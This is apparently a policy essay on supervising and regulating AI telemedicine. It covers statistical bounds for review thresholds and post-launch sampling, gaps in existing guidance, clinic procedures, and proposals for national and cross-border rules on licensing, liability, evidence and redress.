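Utah lets systems move to looser review after about 250 cases and again after 1,000. If doctors check 250 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2% (the 95% upper bound), by the same reasoning as for the first 100 patients in Al-Ahsa. After 1,000 cases with no serious errors, the bound falls to about 0.3%. For a service with 10,000 patients a year, those rates would mean 120 and 30 serious errors a year. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have noticed every error and that later patients resemble the first ones.

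Agreement rates are similarly uncertain. If the system and the doctors agree in 238 of 250 cases, the observed rate is 95.2%, just enough to pass a 95% threshold, but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 92% to 97%. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass this test about one time in ten. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 95%, the clinic would need agreement in at least 245 of the 250 cases. An SOP should therefore apply the threshold to the lower end of the range. The only downside would be some delay for the company.

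Sampling after launch is weaker than it looks. Suppose one case in 200 is wrong:

| Cases sampled | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 300 | 78% |
| 600 | 95% |

A service that handles 1,000 cases a month and checks 5% of them reviews 50. If 0.5% of its decisions were wrong, it would need about a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong decision. A reviewer who spots only half of the errors would have to check 100 cases to find as many, on average, as a careful reviewer would find in 50.

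Random samples are still necessary, because only they give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. But the clinic can add a second sample of risky cases, such as those where the patient takes several medicines or changed an answer during the chat. If all the errors fell in the riskiest tenth of cases, one in 20 of those cases would be wrong, and a sample of 50 from that group would find at least one error more than 90% of the time. The clinic could also test its reviewers by slipping in invented cases with known mistakes.

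### What existing documents leave out

A clinic can draw on several documents when writing its SOP, but most are too general for staff to follow as a protocol. Two examples are the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and ISO 13131, a 2021 international standard on telehealth. The WHO guidance makes recommendations to governments, developers and health care providers, including that independent parties should audit widely used models after release. ISO 13131 helps providers plan for quality by identifying risks and setting their own objectives, but it covers telehealth in general and sets no confidence threshold for AI systems.

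The closest American document is the joint guidance that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. It has seven elements, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). The Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists some of the duties: hospitals should disclose AI use that affects a patient's care, obtain consent where relevant, keep audit logs, test tools after deployment and monitor tools more often the closer they are to patient care. Hospitals should also check AI tools on their own patients and communicate with suppliers about changes in performance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

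These duties are sound, but they are meant for a hospital that has a compliance department and buys tools from suppliers, not for a company whose whole service is the tool. The table compares them with Hemalatha and colleagues' telemedicine workflow.

| Clause | Joint Commission and CHAI | Triage workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Risk management for each tool | A check of eligibility, without criteria |
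| Identity and location | Access controls | Identity only |
| Consent and disclosure | Yes, including AI use | Consent, without an AI notice |
| Minimum history and images | No | No |
| Confidence threshold | No | No |
| Hard stops | No | No |
| Escalation with a time limit | No | No |
| Emergencies where the patient is | No | No |
| Prescribing limits | No | Doctor's signature and pharmacy checks |
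| Records | Audit logs | Permanent logs of each action |
| Handover to local care | No | No |
| Model updates | Contact with suppliers | No |
| Incident reports | Voluntary and blinded | Alerts about misuse of data |
| Suspension | Reports to the governing board | No |

The gaps are mostly in the middle of the consultation, during clinical care, when the patient is at greatest risk. Voluntary, blinded reports to independent organisations can help hospitals learn from each other's mistakes, but they cannot replace reports to a regulator, which has to know whose system to stop.

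In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, and CHAI released playbooks on topics such as risk assessment and supplier management. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification is for hospitals and health systems and does not cover individual AI products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it also does not evaluate appropriate use cases. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate while running a bladder infection chatbot that has no rule to halt the chat when a patient reports a fever.

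### Do strict procedures put clinicians off?

Fourteen clauses are a lot for a small clinic. Some of the Western Australian clinicians and staff warned Chen and colleagues that restrictive guidelines could lower uptake and make the service less efficient. The same group also thought a wider rollout would probably need standards, including a list of suitable conditions and the tests each one requires.

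The 19 Iranian health policymakers interviewed for *Challenges and solutions for implementing telemedicine in Iran from health policymakers' perspective* (Hosseini, Boushehri and Alimohammadzadeh, 2024) also reported that a lack of operational standards had made institutions hesitate to offer telemedicine, and that strict rules and unnecessary licences at each stage deterred providers. Both studies collected opinions about telemedicine between humans, and neither measured uptake before and after a new rule.

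The Iranian complaint about licences concerns permission to start, which a clinic's SOP does not affect. The Australian complaint is more relevant. The service there partly addressed it with a booking system that asked optometrists only for key information, so referrals took little time. An AI clinic can do the same by letting the software collect the history and fill in the record, leaving the judgment to the doctor. It can also keep hard stops fixed while letting doctors depart from other clauses if they record a reason. Local details such as emergency numbers should vary by location.

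Too many false alarms are a more serious threat, since staff learn to ignore them. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of its system's referrals to them overly cautious. A clinic that finds a similar share should loosen the rule responsible, after the same testing it requires for a model update, rather than let doctors click past it. High uptake does not prove that a procedure is good. MaNaDr's doctors apparently did not find its rules too restrictive, yet the platform had more than 100,000 consultations of a minute or less in a single month.

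## What legal guidelines would need to settle, and the proposals for common rules

A clinic can decide for itself when its software must stop and how soon a doctor must take over. It cannot decide whether a pharmacy has to honour a prescription that software wrote, or which court will hear a foreign patient's claim. Legal guidelines for AI telemedicine would have to answer six such questions:

1. May software perform a medical act such as diagnosing or prescribing, and if so, for which conditions?
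2. Which person or company answers for the act when no clinician reviewed it beforehand?
3. Whose law applies when the patient, the clinic and the software company are in different countries?
4. What evidence is enough to let the software act, and who checks it?
5. Who can withdraw the approval, on what grounds, and does the withdrawal have any effect in other countries?
6. Where does a patient abroad complain, how does she get the evidence, and who pays her if she wins?

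No worldwide agreement answers these questions. Wrinkle (2022), in *Telemedicine Across Borders*, found that the WHO's International Health Regulations cover surveillance and reporting in health emergencies but not cross-border treatment. The Barcelona travel clinic treated its patients abroad by chat without a legal framework, which contradicts Wrinkle's further claim that such treatment cannot exist without one.

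### Two ways to decide whose law applies

Under mutual recognition, countries accept providers that another country has authorised. The EU's country-of-origin rule for telemedicine works this way, and a treaty could extend it to other countries. Mutual recognition settles whose law applies and leaves most other questions to the provider's home country.

The main danger is still that companies will choose the country with the weakest rules, a possibility that *Doctors Without Borders?* (2022), a book chapter on the law of cross-border eHealth, also raises. Software makes this danger worse because one lenient approval could make an AI system available to patients in every participating country the next day, whereas a lenient country cannot train thousands of extra doctors in a month. EU countries accept each other's doctors partly because EU law sets minimum requirements for medical training.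 EU law sets no equivalent requirements for software that practises medicine alone, so governments would need to agree on some before they could safely recognise each other's approvals.

Requiring doctors to be licensed where the patient is, as the United States does, leaves control with the patient's local authorities. Countries could follow the model of the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact between American states and share their checks on doctors. Every patient would then have a local board that could discipline her doctor, but she would still have to sue for compensation.

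American states can rely on each other's checks on doctors partly because their doctors take the same national examinations. Doctors in different countries do not, and AI systems take no such examination anywhere. A compact between countries would therefore help only the doctors who sign for the software. A company that served 40 countries would still need a locally licensed doctor in each, which could discourage it from serving small countries.

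### A licence for the software

Bressman, Shachar and Stern have suggested licences for medical AI, as have lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho. H.R. 238, the federal bill on software as a prescriber, would depend on state laws of this kind. An authority would test the system, allow its use under supervision, and relax that supervision if it performed well. Within one territory, such a licence could settle what the software may do, who is liable at each stage, what evidence is enough and who can withdraw permission. It would have no force abroad unless other countries agreed to recognise it.

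Health professions oppose giving software this much authority. In a statement to the World Health Assembly in May 2026, the World Health Professions Alliance, which speaks for 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, said that regulation must ensure that licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority" (WHPA (2026)). Its members have an obvious interest in that outcome, but others want it too. Patient Safety Learning, summarising responses to a British call for evidence, reports a strong consensus that AI should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions, and that patients and the public expected a human clinician to check them. These responses show what people want from the law, but not whether human checks make care safer.

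A more practical objection is that the threat of losing a licence does not influence software as it does a doctor, whose livelihood depends on it. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a British taskforce of legal experts has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The licence would therefore have to bind a company, and the company would need insurance or other assets that an injured patient could claim. Otherwise its owners could close it after a serious failure and start another.

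### Pilots whose results other regulators accept

Regulators could accept evidence from a supervised pilot elsewhere, such as Utah's, instead of running their own. The joint federal and state sandboxes that ATA Action wants could produce evidence that several authorities trust.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, already runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, where it tests real products with developers and health services. According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), applications for the third phase opened on 6 October 2026, and the programme has three more years of funding. It will test how to monitor AI devices after health services start using them. On 23 November, the agency announced another sandbox, for digital mental health technologies, in *AI in Mental Health Airlock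 to support safe innovation* (2026).

The Airlock's results will inform the MHRA's guidance, but regulators abroad have no duty to accept them. The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a precedent for sharing part of the work. It lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use one audit of a manufacturer's quality system, though each regulator still decides which devices may go on sale.

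Clinical results are harder to share than audits. Portincasa and colleagues note that FDA clearances often rely on non-public past records from one institution. A foreign regulator that accepted such a clearance would be relying on a conclusion it could not check. Portincasa and colleagues add that FDA clearance does not satisfy the EU AI Act and that a device certified in the EU still needs separate American review. They expect the two systems to remain different.

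Some pilot findings apply more widely than others. Legion Health's system in Utah must stop when a patient reports suicidal thoughts. A pilot there could show that patients cannot persuade the system to continue, and that result would hold wherever the same code runs. But the pilot could not show that the system recognises suicidal thoughts in a patient who writes in Polish.

### Device regulators, the WHO and HealthAI

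The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together national device regulators to write guidance that each may adopt. In January 2025 it published ten principles for developing medical devices with machine learning. These include using representative data in clinical evaluation and keeping training data separate from test data. RAPS (2025) describes the principles as practically identical to those the US, the UK and Canada presented in 2021.

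More detailed guidance is being drafted in IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), dated 7 April. According to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026), the framework covers AI devices from design to decommissioning, and the group's chairs are officials from the FDA and the MHRA. The consultation closed on 11 July, and the group says it will consider the comments before finalising the document (IMDRF, 2026). The framework could help to answer the question about evidence, but it cannot answer the question about medical acts, because most device regulators have no power over who practises medicine.

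Adoption of the forum's guidance is voluntary and can be slow. In 2013 the forum published guidance on giving every medical device a unique identifier. By 2026, eight jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, had implemented it, according to IMDRF (2026). Japan, South Korea, Russia and the UK had done so only partly, and Canada and Argentina were listed in neither group. Members report their own status, and "partly" can mean that a country's rules leave out some elements or cover fewer products, according to IMDRF (2025). Guidance on evidence should be cheaper to adopt than identifiers, which require new labels and databases.

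The WHO reaches far more countries than the forum, but its advice is more general. In November 2025, its European office urged governments to clarify who is accountable for AI, set up ways for injured patients to get redress, and ensure that AI systems are tested before they reach patients (WHO/Europe). This advice covers three of the six questions but leaves each government to decide who pays and how much testing is enough.

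Common global rules are some way off. WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026) reports that member states extended the current digital health strategy to 2027 and asked for a successor. Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’* reports that Cameroon, speaking for the African region, shifted the WHO Executive Board's debate from technical standards to ownership, and concludes that a formal global standard "remains elusive". Transform Health (2026), a campaign coalition, wants the World Health Assembly to adopt a resolution on health data governance in May 2027. Such a resolution could help with records but would not settle who may diagnose.

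Governments also need the staff and skills to apply whatever they agree on. The WHO's European office ran a five-week online forum with participants from 105 countries, who concluded that the main obstacle to responsible AI was the weakness of the institutions that govern it. According to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, they thought a country might sometimes have to delay or reject a tool it could not govern. The participants were not a representative sample, and the largest group came from academic institutions. Their point still applies to most of these proposals, because a regulator that cannot understand a technical file gains little from a common format for it.

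HealthAI, a small non-profit organisation in Geneva, tries to build that capacity. It trains regulators and connects them through its Global Regulatory Network, which has a system for members to warn each other about adverse events (HealthAI's *What is the GRN?*). The first countries formally joined in 2025 (HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The Philippines followed in March 2026 (HealthAI, 2026), and Portugal has become the first EU member state to join (HealthAI).

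The network cannot order a company to stop, and its warnings depend on what members find out. HealthAI also plans a "Global Public Repository" of registered AI tools, but its *Global Regulatory Network* says that only members will have access. Patients will therefore not be able to check there whether another country has had trouble with a chatbot.

### The UK's national commission

The UK has the most developed national plan among these proposals. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the recommendations of 10 September. The commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, in which new AI models would work under close supervision before they received fuller authorisation. The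 commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and a way for the public to look up safety information, including adverse incidents, for individual devices.

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission would divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. It recommends that contracts between a manufacturer and a healthcare provider state which risk controls each party must supply. The commission also found that many manufacturers put their own AI software in the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about its risks.

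On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but this does not change the law. It promises only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on device classification in 2027. A full timetable is due by spring 2027.

The most serious omission concerns liability. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, welcomed the report but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. It fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for software errors they could not realistically prevent. Medical Protection would save money if developers paid more claims, but the commissioners had also agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption (MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public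 minutes*). Their proposals for contracts would help a hospital recover money from a manufacturer, but would not by themselves make clear to an injured patient whom to sue, since she is not a party to those contracts.

The commission asked the government to work with health organisations on access to redress. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has published guidance on how its schemes apply to AI. Neither step does much to help a patient in London who uses a private online clinic in another country.

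The table compares how the eight proposals would answer the six questions.

| Proposal | May software act alone? | Who answers for it? | Whose law applies? | What evidence is enough? | Who withdraws approval? | Redress abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Home country decides | Home country decides | The provider's | Home country decides | Home country | Complaint goes abroad |
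| Patient location with compacts | Each country decides | Local licence holder | The patient's | Each country decides | Local board | Complaint stays at home |
| Licence for AI | Yes, within its terms | Set by the licence | No answer | Licensing test | Licensing body | No answer |
| Shared pilots | Yes, for a time | Set by the pilot | No answer | Shared results | Host regulator | No answer |
| IMDRF guidance | No answer | No answer | No answer | Shared principles | No answer | No answer |
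| WHO guidance | No answer | Governments should decide | No answer | General advice | No answer | Governments should decide |
| HealthAI network | No answer | No answer | No answer | Training for regulators | Warnings only | No answer |
| UK commission | Human oversight expected | Shared responsibility | No answer | Staged authorisation | MHRA, with more power | No answer |

No single proposal covers everything, but national licensing of AI systems and the patient-location rule fit together well. If each country adopted both, patients would have local law, a local authority and a local place to complain. But a company would need a separate licence for the same software in every country it served, which supporters of uniform rules want to avoid.

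### The argument for uniform rules

Their argument has four premises:

1. The same software runs in every country.
2. If it is safe in one country, it is therefore safe in the others, and repeating the tests wastes money.
3. Different rules harm patients, because companies withhold services and no regulator sees all the errors.
4. Governments can now write a common rule that is good enough to keep.

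The same code often runs in every country, although companies may adapt a service to each market, but the software is not necessarily equally safe everywhere. A system that recommends an antibiotic for a bladder infection needs data on which drugs local pharmacies stock and which bacteria have become resistant to them. Advice to see a doctor within a day is safe only where the patient can get an appointment that soon. Tests that depend on such local conditions are worth repeating in each country, but there is little point in repeating a test of whether the software records every decision.

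There is limited evidence that differences between countries' rules harm patients, since the law may not be the main reason companies withhold services such as ChatGPT Health from Europe. The claim that these differences delay the discovery of errors is stronger, because a fault that affects one consultation in 10,000 may go unnoticed for years in a small country even after another country's regulator has received reports of it.

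The case for a worldwide treaty is weakest in assuming that governments already know enough to write a lasting common rule. India banned AI prescribing in 2020, and China's trial rules on online care date from 2022. If the United States had joined a treaty that copied either, Utah could not have produced its figures on renewals unless the country broke or left the treaty. A permissive treaty could have been just as hard to correct. The EU could delay the AI Act's high-risk duties through its own parliament and Council, but changing a worldwide treaty would need the agreement of many more governments. Wrinkle, who wants a stronger international framework, also considers a single global solution impracticable.

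Supporters of national experiments answer that different rules produce evidence about which rules work. This is their best argument, but countries, like American states, can learn from each other's experiments only if they measure the results in the same way, so the argument also supports common measurement.

### What could be common and what may stay national

Incident reports are the best place to start on common rules. A common report could include the software version, what the patient told the software, what it answered, whether a clinician saw the case and what harm followed. If a country has 2,000 AI consultations a year and a fault causes harm in one consultation in 10,000, the country has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one case in a year. Ten such countries that shared their reports would have about an 86% chance. The real chances are lower, because patients and clinics won't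 report every case. Companies may fear that reports will expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits, but regulators could exchange the reports confidentially and publish only the totals.

Regulators could also agree on a common format for evidence, requiring every pilot to report the number of cases, the patients' ages and languages, missed emergencies, unnecessary referrals, and whether the reviewing doctors had already seen the AI system's answer. If five pilots found no serious errors in a total of 5,000 cases, the upper bound on the true rate of serious errors would be about 0.06%, compared with about 0.3% for a single pilot of 1,000 cases. Regulators could combine the results only if the pilots used the same version of the system, involved similar patients and defined errors the same way.

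Logs need common fields so that when an Austrian patient sues an Irish company that uses an American model, for example, her expert can read the record. A common format would not require a common database, so health data could stay under each country's privacy law.

Countries could share part of the process for withdrawing AI systems. A regulator that suspends a system could notify the others at once, and they could be required to follow the suspension or explain within a few days why they won't. Each country would keep the final decision, since a fault in handling one language may not matter elsewhere. One overcautious regulator could still damage a company's business everywhere, though it would help the company if a foreign regulator publicly rejected the suspension.

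Other matters can stay national with little loss. Countries have different medicines, insurance systems and numbers of doctors, so each can decide which drugs software may prescribe, when a patient needs a physical examination and what public insurance covers. They can also reasonably disagree about whether software should act alone, provided that they use the same error figures. A country with few doctors may accept a risk that a country with many would refuse.

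A country could make redress easier for its patients without a treaty by requiring every foreign AI service to appoint a local representative and buy insurance there before it treats residents. EU product law already makes such a representative liable but does not require insurance. Within the EU, the country-of-origin rule would limit what Austria could demand of an Irish clinic, so the requirement would probably have to come from EU law. It would also add costs for small companies, which countries could keep down by accepting a single insurance policy that covers patients in all of them.
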